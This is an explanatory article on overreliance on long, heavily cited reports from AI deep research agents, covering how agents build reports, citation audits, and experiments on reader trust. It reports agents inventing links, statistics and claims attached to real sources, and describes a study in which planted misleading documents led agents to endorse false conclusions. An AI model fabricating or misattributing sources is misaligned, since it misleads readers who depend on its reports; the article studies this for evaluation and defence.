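# Overreliance on long, heavily cited AI research reports

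## What is an AI research report, and what counts as relying on it too much?

An AI research report is a long, structured document with citations, written by a deep research agent that runs many web searches by itself and reads the results. The agent is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with access to a search engine and a browser. Overreliance on such a report means accepting claims in it that are wrong, or accepting its claims with more confidence than their accuracy warrants. Length, polish and dense citations may encourage this.

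Google released an early product of this kind for its Gemini assistant in December 2024, according to Xu and Peng's *A Comprehensive Survey of Deep Research* (2025). OpenAI and Perplexity followed in February 2025 and Anthropic in April. In *Introducing deep research* (2025), OpenAI promised a report "at the level of a research analyst", drawn from hundreds of online sources in 5 to 30 minutes. OpenAI's current help page, *Deep research in ChatGPT*, describes a full-screen report with a table of contents, a list of the sources used and a history of the agent's activity. For quick facts, OpenAI recommends ordinary search, which returns a short summary with links. The distinction matters for the evidence on trust because most experiments on how readers respond to AI citations used short answers, not long reports.

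### How an agent produces a report

Products differ, but *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes them as converging on a loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesizing. Many systems divide this work among several language models with separate instructions, and developers call each of these an agent too. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compare this arrangement to a game of telephone, since each agent passes on a condensed version of what it received. They traced errors, including invented content and lost or incomplete citations, through three open-source systems (AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit) on 20 research questions. The grader was a language model (an LLM judge), whose labels matched those of human annotators on 76% of 50 sampled sentences.

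The agent begins by making a plan. It may ask the user clarifying questions, and then it splits the request into sub-questions. In Anthropic's account of its Research tool, quoted in Willison's blog post *Anthropic* (2025), a lead agent saves its plan to a separate memory so that the plan survives when the text in the model's working context grows too long. It then gives sub-questions to three to five subagents that search in parallel. A bad plan can spoil the report before any claim is written. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes plans that silently drop a condition, such as "full-time" in a request about jobs. The resulting report could answer a different question even if every citation in it is sound.

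The agent then sends queries to a search engine and chooses which results to open. If it chooses poor sources, its claims can match those sources and still be false. Human testers at Anthropic noticed that early versions of the company's agents preferred content farms (sites that mass-produce pages to rank well in search engines) to lower-ranked academic PDFs and personal blogs. The company added advice on source quality to the agents' instructions, which helped. An agent also may not read everything it finds. The pipeline in *MuninAI* (2026), a research agent for independent research groups, retrieves about 100 candidates and selects 25 to 30 to read in full.

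The agent then shortens each page by copying out passages or writing a summary. When the model handled one document at a time, Hirsch and colleagues found mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of the sampled outputs, depending on the system. AI-Q also uses summaries that cover all the pages returned for a query, and 62% of the sampled sentences in those contained a mistake. Even an exact quotation can mislead if the agent leaves out the neighbouring sentence that restricts a finding to, say, one age group.

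Another agent uses these extracts to write notes that combine several sources. Between 47% and 71% of the sampled sentences in such notes had something wrong with them. One note in AI-Q correctly cited a press release by the accounting firm PwC for a $1 billion investment in AI, but added that the sum was about 0.5% of the firm's annual fee income. That percentage came from other documents, which the note did not cite, so a reader who checked the press release would not find it.

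An orchestrator, the agent that runs the whole process, turns the notes into the finished report. AI-Q's orchestrator made fewer mistakes per sentence than the note-writing agent, but it introduced 84.7% of the citation errors in the final reports because much of what the other agents write never reaches them. Most of its errors were in bookkeeping, such as a missing or incomplete citation, and about 30% were invented content. In reports from TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model, 95% of the errors were invented content, often a precise statistic attached to a source that does not contain it. *ReadingMachine* (2026), which describes a system for synthesizing large collections of documents, reports that citations were also lost during rewriting, as the system worked leftover findings into an existing text. A repair step meant to restore them did not work at first. The suggested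 explanation is that language models learn to write readable paragraphs, which rarely carry long strings of references.

The last step is attaching the citations. A model can write a sentence first and then look for a passage that resembles it, which Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested for it in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They had a model answer a question from five passages, copied four consecutive words of the answer into a passage the model had not cited, and ran the model again. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary. The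 citation moved to the altered passage in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 3% on a fourth set based on other web pages. These were short answers from a small model, so the rates do not carry over to long reports, but post-rationalization might still occur in them because the model has many more similar passages to confuse.

An error that enters early can pass through every later step intact. In a case that Hirsch and colleagues reconstructed, AI-Q's search tool summarized several pages about a new United States Space Force office and added a commitment, found in none of them, to put tracking data into shared databases. The next agent restated the commitment and attached the links that came with the summary, and the orchestrator kept the claim when it condensed that agent's note. The finished report carried an invented claim with links to real articles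 on the right subject. Zhan and colleagues looked for such chains in six agents, on 100 tasks that they selected for provoking errors. Under 2% of all research steps built on an earlier invention. But when one error did lead to another in the Gemini and OpenAI agents, the original error came in the first third of the process more than 57% of the time.

### Four properties of a cited claim

The Space Force sentence would survive a quick look and fail a close one, because a citation can be good in some respects and bad in others. Four properties need separating:

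- Existence: there is such a source. A reference to a source that does not exist is a fabricated citation.
- Topic: the source deals with the subject of the claim.
- Support: the source states or implies the claim. If it does not, the claim is an unsupported claim, whether or not it is true.
- Truth: the claim is correct.

Suppose a report on a city's cycle lanes includes the claim that a new protected lane raised sales in nearby shops by 12%, with a link to the transport department's evaluation of the lane. The evaluation exists and covers that lane, but it doesn't support the claim because it contains only counts of cyclists and accidents. The claim would still be unsupported if a survey of shopkeepers that the report doesn't cite had found a 12% rise.

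The same report says the city has 240 kilometres of protected lane and cites a newspaper article that gives that figure. The source supports the claim, but the claim is false because the journalist included lanes marked only with paint. The protected network is 90 kilometres long.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives a well-known test for whether sources support a statement. A statement *s* is attributable to a set of passages *P* if an ordinary hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm "According to *P*, *s*". The passages need not contain the statement word for word. If they give George Harrison's date of birth as February 1943 and the release of his first solo album as November 1968, they support the statement that he was 25 when the album came out. By design, the test does not assess whether the statement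 is true or how good the source is.

Later work does not always distinguish these terms. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) checked whether the links in AI research reports open, whether the pages are relevant and whether they support the facts in the claim. They call the third check factual accuracy, but it tests support, so the 240-kilometre claim would pass. Their first check also differs slightly from existence, since a link to a real article behind a paywall fails it.

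It was already known in 2022 that a source can support a false claim. That year, the AI company DeepMind trained a model called GopherCite to back its short answers with exact quotations, and Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) warned in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* that "not all claims supported by evidence are true". A reader who opens a cited source can quickly see whether it exists and is on topic. Judging whether it supports the claim means finding and reading the right passage, and judging whether the claim is true may require other sources. Onweller and colleagues found that agents do best on the properties that are easiest to check.

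### Trust, reliance, overreliance and calibration

Trust is a reader's belief that a report is accurate. Researchers usually measure it by asking for a rating. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the report or adopting its claims. The two often go together, but an analyst with a deadline may doubt a report and paste its figures into a memo anyway, while someone else may rate the same report highly and never use it. A study that collects only ratings therefore does not measure reliance.

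Calibration is the match between confidence and the share of claims that are correct. If 80 of the 100 claims in a report are correct, a reader who feels 80% sure of each one is well calibrated, one who feels 95% sure is overconfident, and one who feels 50% sure is underconfident. The term also applies to the confidence that a report expresses. When OpenAI launched its agent in 2025, it listed weak calibration as a known limitation and said the agent often failed to convey uncertainty accurately.

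Whether a reader relies too much on a report depends on how accurate it is. Strong confidence in a report with 98 correct claims out of 100 is not a mistake, even though a reader who accepts all of it will accept two false claims, but the same confidence is a mistake when only 80 are correct. An experiment showing that citations raise trust therefore does not by itself demonstrate overreliance. The experimenter must also know how accurate the material was and whether trust rose as much for wrong claims as for right ones.

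Rejecting good reports is also a mistake. A reader who rejects the report with 80 correct claims and 20 errors avoids the errors but loses the correct claims, along with the hours the agent might have saved. Checking everything also takes time. At three minutes a source, a report with 60 citations takes three hours to verify. How much checking is sensible depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A warning label that made people distrust all reports equally would only replace overreliance with the rejection of good reports.

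### Length and citations as signs of effort

One hypothesis is that readers trust AI research reports more than their accuracy warrants because they judge them as they would a person's work. A person who writes forty orderly pages with sixty references has normally worked on them for days or weeks, and people who put in that effort tend to be careful with the facts too. Readers who cannot check the facts in a person's report can therefore treat length, structure and citations as signs of care. A deep research agent produces all three within minutes, whether or not its claims match their sources.

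A small calculation shows why cheap production would weaken the signs. Suppose half of all reports are careful, and that 80% of the careful ones but only 20% of the careless ones are long and full of citations. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a long, heavily cited report is careful is then

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8.

Now suppose a machine gives the same appearance to 95% of both kinds. The probability falls to 0.5, where it stood before the reader looked at the report, because the appearance no longer distinguishes one kind from the other.

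Several researchers have voiced parts of this worry. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), which studied short answers, warned of a "facade of trustworthiness" when fluent and seemingly useful text comes with poor citations. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited both short answers and long reports, and observed that some systems list many links without citing them anywhere in the text, which creates "a false impression of validation". Even a count of sources that the text does cite can mislead, because it doesn't show how many the agent read in full. *MuninAI* partly addresses this by recording with each citation whether the agent read the full text, the abstract or only a snippet. These observations describe the documents and don't measure how readers respond to them.

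The hypothesis holds only if readers respond to these features and the features are poor guides to accuracy in machine-written reports. The first condition might be false, because readers might discount anything they know a machine wrote, or judge a report by the company's name or by whether it agrees with what they already think. The second might be false if reports that took a machine more work are more accurate. OpenAI reported that its agent did better on expert-level tasks when it could browse more, whereas Onweller and colleagues found that the share of supported claims fell as the number of searches and other tool calls rose. Both results can be true, since an agent that searches longer may find better answers and still lose track of which page each fact came from.

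## How often do the cited sources support the claims?

In most audits of AI research reports, the cited sources support 40% to 80% of the claims, though a few results are far lower. The figure depends on the agent and on how the auditor counts. Nearly all the evidence comes from long reports, with a few results on shorter answers for comparison.

### How an audit works

The auditor splits the report into claims, usually one per sentence, and pairs each claim with its citation. A program downloads the cited page. A person or an LLM judge then decides whether the page supports the claim, and the score is the share of pairs that pass.

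Pairing claims with citations is harder than it sounds, because a citation at the end of a paragraph might cover only the last sentence or all of them. Onweller and colleagues apply it to every uncited sentence before it in the same passage, so an introductory remark that needed no source can count as a failure. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, also check sentences with no citation nearby. A language model looks for the earlier sentences that a sentence *s* depends on, and *s* inherits their citations:

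V(s) = C(s) ∪ C(s₁) ∪ C(s₂) ∪ …

Here C(s) is the set of citations in the sentence, s₁ and s₂ are the earlier sentences, and V(s) is the set of sources the judge reads. If a report's conclusion repeats a figure from its third page, the judge checks the conclusion against the source cited there.

Citation accuracy and the unsupported rate sound like similar measures, but they can give very different results. For each statement in a response, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues record which of the listed sources it cites and which support it. Citation accuracy is the share of citations whose source supports the statement. The unsupported rate is the share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources supports. In their illustration, four of a response's seven citations are accurate, so citation accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. One of its six relevant statements is supported by none of the sources,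 so the unsupported rate is 1/6, or 17%. One of the three inaccurate citations belongs to a statement that another listed source supports, so it lowers citation accuracy without raising the unsupported rate.

Most auditors use an LLM judge because there are too many judgments for people to make. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues needed about 80,000. On a sample of 100, their judge's verdicts had a correlation of 0.62 with human labels, which is moderate agreement. Other judges have done better. *LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared 837 automatic labels for legal citations with a legal expert's, and about 90% matched. The task isn't trivial for people either, since a source might not use the same words as the claim. Hirsch and colleagues therefore told their annotators to search for paraphrases of the claim's key terms.

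### Links to pages that never existed

Fabricated citations are the easiest fault to detect automatically. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested more than 15,000 links from Google's and OpenAI's deep research agents. The reports answered questions from DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks that several of the other audits also use. When a link failed, the researchers looked for the address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. If the archive had a copy, they counted the page as real but offline; otherwise, they counted the link as invented.

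By this measure, 13.3% of the links from Google's agent and 3.5% of those from OpenAI's were invented. Another 5.2% and 6.6%, respectively, led to pages that had gone offline. The two agents together had a higher rate of invented links than eight models with ordinary web search (10.7% against 4.8%), mostly because Google's agent supplied almost three quarters of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight ordinary models. The method counts a real page as invented if the archive never saved it, so the true rates may be lower, although Rao and colleagues regard their estimates as conservative. All these systems date from 2025 or earlier.

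Invented links are also fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests whether a link works and had them answer 435 expert-written questions. The share of failing links fell from 5–16% to below 1%. A much weaker model called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged.

### Working links, unsupported claims

Onweller and colleagues tested 14 language models on questions from a pool of 130, checking whether the cited links worked, whether the pages were relevant, and whether they supported the claims. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of the cited pages were relevant, but the share of claims supported by the cited page ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. For GPT-5.4, practically every link worked and 94% of pages were relevant, but only 48% of claims were supported.

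There are several reasons not to read these percentages too literally:

- The judge failed a claim if the page contradicted it, if the page didn't mention it, or if the judge was uncertain. The first two are failures of support, but an uncertain verdict may hide a claim that the page does support.
- The judge compared each claim with one source at a time. A sentence that correctly combines facts from two pages could fail against both.
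- For the relevance test, the researchers cut every page to its first 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. They don't mention a cut for the support test. If they made the same one there, any evidence further down the page counted as missing.
- They ran every model in an agent of their own, with instructions on citation format and a minimum amount of searching. ChatGPT's or Gemini's own research product might do better or worse.
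- They reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's verdicts by hand to calibrate it, but don't report how often it agreed with people.

It is also unclear how many questions each model answered. One model produced a cited report on 83.3% of questions, two others on 93.3% and a fourth on 96.7%. No whole number out of 130 gives these percentages, but 25, 28 and 29 out of 30 do, so each model may have answered only 30 questions.

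Most of these choices would lower the score, so the true share of supported claims may be higher than 39% to 77%. The choices matter less for comparisons between models, since the same rules applied to every model.

A failed check also doesn't mean that the claim is false. *MagTrace* (2026), a study of systems that look up the magnetic properties of materials, separates sources that contradict a claim from sources that don't address it. When the systems could search, 5% to 7% of the cited abstracts contradicted the claim, and a larger share didn't address it. Without search, 17% contradicted the claim. These were short entries in one field of physics, but if long reports follow the same pattern, most unsupported claims have a source that doesn't address them.

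### Audits of commercial products

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues tested the products themselves in August 2025, putting 303 questions to nine systems, five of which were deep research agents. The questions came from a website on public controversies (168) and from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology (135). The eight measures include citation accuracy, the unsupported rate, one-sidedness, overconfidence and sources that a report lists but never cites. The table gives the results for the five agents. The number of citations is estimated by multiplying the average number of statements by the average number of citations per statement.

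| Agent | Citations per report | Citation accuracy | Relevant statements that no listed source supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | about 200 | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| YouChat deep research | about 42 | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | about 11 | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | about 6 | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research | about 5 | 50.3% | 53.6% |

The 97.5% figure for Perplexity is hard to believe. A Perplexity report had about six citations, and if 58% of them were accurate, three or four supported the statements they were attached to. But a report also had about seven relevant statements, and if 97.5% of these lacked support, only about one report in six had any supported relevant statements. Both figures can hold only if the judge classed nearly all the statements with accurate citations as irrelevant. That would be odd, because the judge's instructions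 describe sentences with a citation as almost always relevant. The figure for Gemini is also uncertain, because the study's table gives its citation accuracy as 50.3% and the text gives 40.3%.

The same study found citation accuracy of 40% to 68% for the shorter answers of three AI search engines. The best agents scored higher, but a deep research mode did not guarantee better citations.

A second audit of commercial agents gives different numbers for some of the same products. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, asked experts to rewrite the tasks in DeepResearch Bench with stricter requirements, which produced FINDER, a set of 100 tasks with 419 checklist items. Citation accuracy was 66% for OpenAI's o3 agent, 57% for Gemini and 5% for Perplexity. Gemini's result is close to the one in the table, but Perplexity scored 58% there.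 The two teams used different questions and different software to extract the citations, so a gap this large may come more from the methods than from the product, and a single audit is weak evidence about any one product.

Zhang and colleagues also examined about 1,000 reports for the kinds of mistakes agents make. Five language models proposed categories, which experts refined over three rounds into a list of 14 failure types called DEFT. The most common type, "strategic content fabrication", made up 19% of all failures. It covers professional-sounding terms, methods or references with no factual basis. Failure to find enough outside information, a retrieval problem, made up 16%, and failure to cross-check important or conflicting information made up 9%. These percentages are shares of failures, so they don't show how many claims or reports contained fabrications. The word "strategic" suggests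 an intention to deceive, which a study of finished reports and activity logs can't establish.

*DEER* gives a broader score because it also covers claims without their own citation. On a 10-point scale for the integrity of outside information, five deep research systems scored between 6.0 and 7.1. Models that wrote reports without searching scored between 1.1 and 2.3, so search helps a great deal. The additional benefit of a dedicated research agent is less clear. OpenAI's agent scored higher than GPT-5 with ordinary search (7.1 against 5.6), but Claude Opus 4.5 scored lower in its research mode than with ordinary search (6.0 against 7.0).

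### Newer models

The models in these audits are no longer the latest, but *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent ones in November 2026, using 360 reports from nine systems on 40 tasks in Chinese and English. Its evidence score covers both source quality and how well the sources support the claims. ChatGPT's agent with GPT-6 scored 86 out of 100, Kimi K3 scored 77, Claude Opus 5 scored 70, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 46 and Qwen 3.8 Max scored 40.

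These scores are not percentages of supported claims, because the evaluator checked only claims that could affect its judgment, and part of each score depends on how a report compares with those of the other eight systems. The evaluator and human readers also agreed less on evidence than on any other quality, making the same choice between two reports (first, second or tie) in 59% of 80 comparisons. The results may also be biased, since the main judge, GPT-5.5, was made by the same company as the winning system, and several of the researchers work at Meituan, whose own agent came second overall. The wide spread in scores suggests that the choice of agent still matters, but no figure yet for late-2026 agents is directly comparable with the 39% to 77% reported by Onweller and colleagues.

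A test of answers to specific questions, rather than long reports, suggests that recent models still overstate what a source contains. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), researchers gave six systems the same papers and asked whether earlier work had studied a research question. Independent checks rejected 26 of 38 claims that a paper closely matched the question. The papers were real and somewhat related to the subject, so a glance at their titles would not have exposed the mistakes.

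### Do more sources make a report less accurate?

Onweller and colleagues limited two models to between 2 and 150 tool calls, mostly searches and page visits. As the limit rose, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. At every limit, more than 92% of the links worked and more than 92% of the pages were relevant. The researchers suggest that a model with more material to combine is more likely to confuse one source with another.

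GPT-5.4's score fell 33 points between 2 and 10 calls, changed fairly little up to 100, and then dropped from 37% to 17% at 150. Claude Opus 4.6's score declined gradually until about 50 calls and then levelled off. The researchers give no sample sizes for this experiment. GPT-5.4's starting score of 78.6% matches 11 supported claims out of 14, so the high scores at two calls could be based on very few claims. Reports based on two calls may also make simpler claims, which are easier to support. The experiment is still the best evidence that extra searching can hurt, because it compares each model with itself.

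Li and colleagues found a similar pattern across systems that write legal research reports in Chinese. They gave each citation three scores between 0 and 1: whether the law or court case exists (*E*), whether the report describes it faithfully (*F*) and whether it supports the claim (*A*). A report's trust score is the average of the products:

Trust = (1/N) × Σ EᵢFᵢAᵢ

If a report cites a real law (1), leaves out something important when describing it (0.5), and uses it for a claim it only partly supports (0.5), the citation scores 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Across nine systems and settings, the correlation between the number of references and this score was −0.92, so systems that gave more references tended to give less reliable ones.

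Li and colleagues warn against concluding that fewer citations are better, because a legal report needs enough authorities to support its analysis. The legal assistant Farui, for example, had the highest trust score, 0.91, but cited little and covered less than half of what the tasks required. The researchers therefore left it out of the main correlation, though including it barely changes the result.

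The correlation also rests on few independent systems, since four of the nine points are the same Qwen model with different search tools. Because the trust score is an average, extra citations of equal quality would not lower it, so either the added citations were worse or the systems that cite more differ in some other way. One comparison supports the first explanation. The trust score of a model that could already search for laws fell from 0.80 to 0.74 when the researchers added a search tool for court cases. Cases were much harder to cite correctly than laws. With both tools, the model cited 146 cases, compared with 4 when it had no search tools, and about a fifth of the 146 could not be matched to a real case.

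Other audits don't show the same relationship, so the number of sources in a report is a poor guide to its accuracy. In the table above, the agents with more citations per report had more accurate citations, and GPT-5 led on both counts. In the study by Rao and colleagues, Google's agent had the most links per question (113) and the highest rate of invented links, but OpenAI's agent had 41 per question and one of the lowest rates.

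### Supported claims that are false

A cited source can fully support a claim and still be wrong. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, chose a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks and had a language model write documents in favour of it. They added these documents to the material the agents could retrieve, without publishing them on the web. They then counted the finished reports in which the agents endorsed the false conclusion, excluding those that only mentioned or refuted it.

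No report endorsed the false conclusion without a planted document. With one planted document, an average of 54.7% of reports endorsed it, across two open-source agents that each ran on three models. Gemini's agent endorsed it in 27% of reports with one planted document and in 54% with three. An auditor who compared the false conclusion with the planted document would mark it as supported.

With three documents, the open-source agents adopted the false conclusion in 61% of cases when the documents looked like academic papers and in 37.5% when they looked like social media posts. The test included only documents that five models, including the three that ran the agents, had all identified as misleading when asked to check them with a search. Yet those three accepted the conclusions during a longer task. An instruction to verify evidence helped only partly, reducing adoption in one of the open-source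 agents from 60–76% to 37–57%.

These rates don't measure how often agents repeat falsehoods in ordinary use, since the researchers made a false document available for every task. Gemini's agent also received the documents through its interface for local files, and it may treat those as more trustworthy than pages from the open web.

### Five claims behind one decision

A rate for single claims can make a report look safer than it is, because a decision often rests on several claims at once. Suppose a manager decides whether to enter a new market on the basis of five claims: the size of the market, its growth, the main competitor's share, a coming regulation and the cost of a licence. If each claim has a 77% chance of support, the best result among the models that Onweller and colleagues tested, and if the errors are independent, the chance that all five have support is

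0.77⁵ ≈ 0.27.

At least one of the five claims would lack support about 73% of the time. At a support rate of 39%, the lowest among the leading models, the chance that all five have support is below 1%. For that chance to reach 90%, the rate would have to be about 98%.

The 27% figure assumes that errors are independent, which is a simplification. If all five claims came from the same badly summarized page, they would tend to fail together, and the chance that all five are supported could be as high as 77%. Errors in real reports probably cluster to some extent, so 27% is more likely too low than too high.

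## Do citations raise trust even when they are wrong?

Citations make people trust AI answers slightly more, and members of the public have shown little sign of noticing faulty ones. Researchers who compare answers to scientific questions seem more discriminating. All this evidence comes from answers that run from a few sentences to several paragraphs, not from long AI research reports.

### The effect of adding citations

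Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. GPT-4 answered in at most three sentences. The researchers randomly gave each participant answers with no citations, one citation or five, and participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant.

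GPT-4 wrote each answer without using the cited pages. The researchers' software then searched Google for the answer's text and attached the top results as citations. The answers with citations were therefore no more accurate on average than those without, yet people trusted them more. The rise was small, and trust was already high without citations. Nobody measured how accurate the answers were, so this doesn't prove overreliance.

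The result is also less certain than the published significance levels suggest. The analysis treats about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten. If ratings from the same person had a correlation of 0.3, the standard error for the effect of valid citations would rise from 0.09 to about 0.17. The estimated effect of 0.39 points would then be a little over twice its standard error instead of about four times.

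A larger experiment, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), found a smaller effect. Its 4,927 participants matched the US adult population in age, gender and ethnicity. Each read answers to nine fixed questions, such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. The answers came from Google's AI search feature and were two or three short paragraphs long. One group of 814 saw them without references, and another of 785 saw the same text with clickable references. The remaining groups saw other designs, including coloured marks for uncertain statements.

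Li and Aral measured trust as the average of five seven-point ratings of how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy an answer seemed. References raised trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.12. The effect on trust is about 0.08 standard deviations, compared with about 0.17 for valid citations in the experiment by Ding and colleagues. In Li and Aral's main analysis, the p-values for trust and sharing were both below 0.001, but they were 0.03 and 0.04 when Li and Aral randomly reshuffled the group assignments 500 times. The evidence for an effect is therefore reasonable but not overwhelming.

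References also made participants spend 5.9 seconds longer on each page and click 0.33 more times, which is evidence against the idea that people stop reading when they see a reference. The extra time was mostly spent on the first three answers. Clicks anywhere on the page were counted, so the increase doesn't show that people opened more sources.

### Random, broken and irrelevant citations

Ding and colleagues gave some participants random citations, which were links the software had found for other people's questions. They state in the abstract that citations raised trust "even when the citations were random", but the body of the paper doesn't establish this.

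In the main analysis, valid citations raised trust by an estimated 0.39 points, and answers with random citations scored 0.27 points lower than those with valid ones. This implies that random citations raised trust by about 0.13 points compared with no citations. A rough calculation from the group sizes gives a standard error of about 0.1 for this difference, so it could easily be due to chance. The only direct comparison with uncited answers is limited to answers whose random citations participants had checked. Those answers averaged 7.55, against 7.73 for uncited answers, and the difference was not significant. People who check citations may already be more suspicious, so this comparison is weak evidence about people who don't.

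Participants trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones, but part of that gap may come from chance differences between the groups. Each citation appeared as a number in brackets, and its web address showed only when the participant moved the mouse over it, so anyone who didn't do this saw the same display in both conditions. Participants checked about a tenth of the cited answers, so those who checked would have had to rate answers with random citations almost 3 points lower to produce the whole gap. They gave those answers an average of 7.55, which is too high for that. Ding and colleagues also found no significant drop in trust in later answers after someone checked a random citation.

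Li and Aral tested faulty references more directly by comparing each person's ratings of answers with valid links and answers with one invalid link. They replaced a single link in each altered answer, using a broken link for five questions and a link to an irrelevant page for two. The invalid link lowered trust by 0.02 points and willingness to share by 0.01, but neither change was statistically significant. Given the margin of error, trust is unlikely to have fallen by much more than 0.05 points, about half the amount that references had raised it.

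Li and Aral conclude that references raise trust even when they are invalid or invented. Their design supports a narrower claim, that one bad link among good ones does little damage, because they did not test answers in which every reference was bad. The result for links to irrelevant pages is also very imprecise. The estimated loss of trust was 0.01 points, with a standard error of 0.07, so these links could have cancelled the entire benefit of references without the experiment detecting it. This imprecision matters because the audits of AI research reports found that most links work and that the usual fault is a page that doesn't support the claim.

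People didn't notice the bad links even when they were paying the most attention. Participants with references spent the most time on their first answer, but those whose first answer contained an invalid link did not trust it significantly less.

### Choosing between two answers

Other evidence comes from preference votes, in which a person sees two AI answers to the same question and picks the better one. These votes can show whether answers with more citations, or better ones, tend to win. They don't measure trust, because someone may prefer an answer for other reasons, such as its clarity or coverage.

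Researchers usually analyse such votes with the Bradley-Terry model, which works much like a chess rating. Each AI system has a strength, and the chance that one system's answer beats another's depends on the difference between their strengths. If the strengths are *a* and *b*, then

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a)).

Two equally strong systems each win half the time, and a system that is stronger by 1 wins 73% of the time. To study citations, researchers add a term for the difference between the two answers:

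P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a − βx)).

Here *x* is the difference between the two answers in a feature such as the number of citations, put on a standard scale. Fitting the model to the votes gives the strengths and β. A positive β means that answers with more citations win more often than the systems' strengths alone would predict. If two systems are equally strong and *x* is 1, a β of 0.2 raises the more heavily cited answer's chance of winning from 50% to 55%.

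In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied this model to 12,652 votes from a public website. Visitors from 136 countries asked their own questions and compared answers from two unnamed AI systems that could search the web. For about 800 conversations, an LLM judge also labelled each citation as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it.

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 20,832 votes from researchers on a similar site for questions about scientific literature. The first 102 participants had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and received an hour of training. In each comparison, both systems worked from the same 30 paper excerpts, and software removed most differences in formatting. The table gives the β values from both sites.

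| Feature of the answer | Miroyan and colleagues (general public) | Zhao and colleagues (researchers) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | +0.209 | +0.039 |
| Supporting citations | +0.285 | +0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | +0.273 | −0.154 (includes contradicting citations) |

Among the general public, irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones. If two equally strong systems differed by 1 on either measure, the one with the higher value would have a 57% chance of winning. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. The cases classed as irrelevant included loosely related sources and claims that went slightly beyond their source, both hard to spot without reading the cited page.

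Miroyan and colleagues call their analysis "purely correlational", and voters may have been responding to thoroughness rather than citations. A thorough answer makes more claims, so it tends to have more supporting citations and more irrelevant ones. Both kinds would then correlate with winning even if nobody looked at them. Longer answers also won more often on this site. The link between citations and winning was strongest for requests for analysis, where thoroughness matters most, and was not significant for requests for practical guidance.

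By contrast, the number of citations hardly affected the researchers' votes, and irrelevant or contradicting citations hurt an answer about as much as supporting ones helped it. The thoroughness explanation is also weaker here because both systems could draw on the same papers.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the votes from SciArena. Their version of the model takes account of which systems wrote the answers and of the subject and type of question. It also controls for length and for how much content is unique to each answer. They separated the number of citations from their diversity, which they measured as

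D = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source *i*. If eight citations go to eight different papers, D is 3. If they are split evenly between two papers, D is 1.

An increase of one standard deviation in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. The first result was barely statistically significant (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 3.5 points), but the second was much clearer.

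The researchers' votes suggest impatience with repeated citations, not with additional sources, because the estimate for the number of citations holds diversity constant. An answer that cites three papers once each has the same diversity as one that cites each of them three times, but the second has nine citations instead of three. Citing a new paper usually raises both the number of citations and their diversity, so the two effects partly cancel out.

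Hou and colleagues found the same pattern in 169 comparisons from another collection, ResearchQA, in which people with PhD-level training judged answers to scientific questions. Diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 11.7 points, while having more citations lowered it by 6.5 points. Mismatches between the citations in the text and the reference list lowered it by 10.1 points. This shows that the judges noticed the mismatches, but they could see a missing entry without opening any source, so it doesn't show that they checked whether the sources supported the claims.

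Developers also use LLM judges instead of people to produce such votes, then train new models on the results. When Hou and colleagues put wrong publication years or scrambled titles into a reference list, four LLM judges became 6 to 20 points less likely to prefer that answer. Swapping the links between references, so that titles led to the wrong pages, changed the judges' preferences by only 2 to 4 points. The judges could not open the links, so they could not penalize a reference that looked right but led to the wrong page.

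### Do sources help people reject wrong answers?

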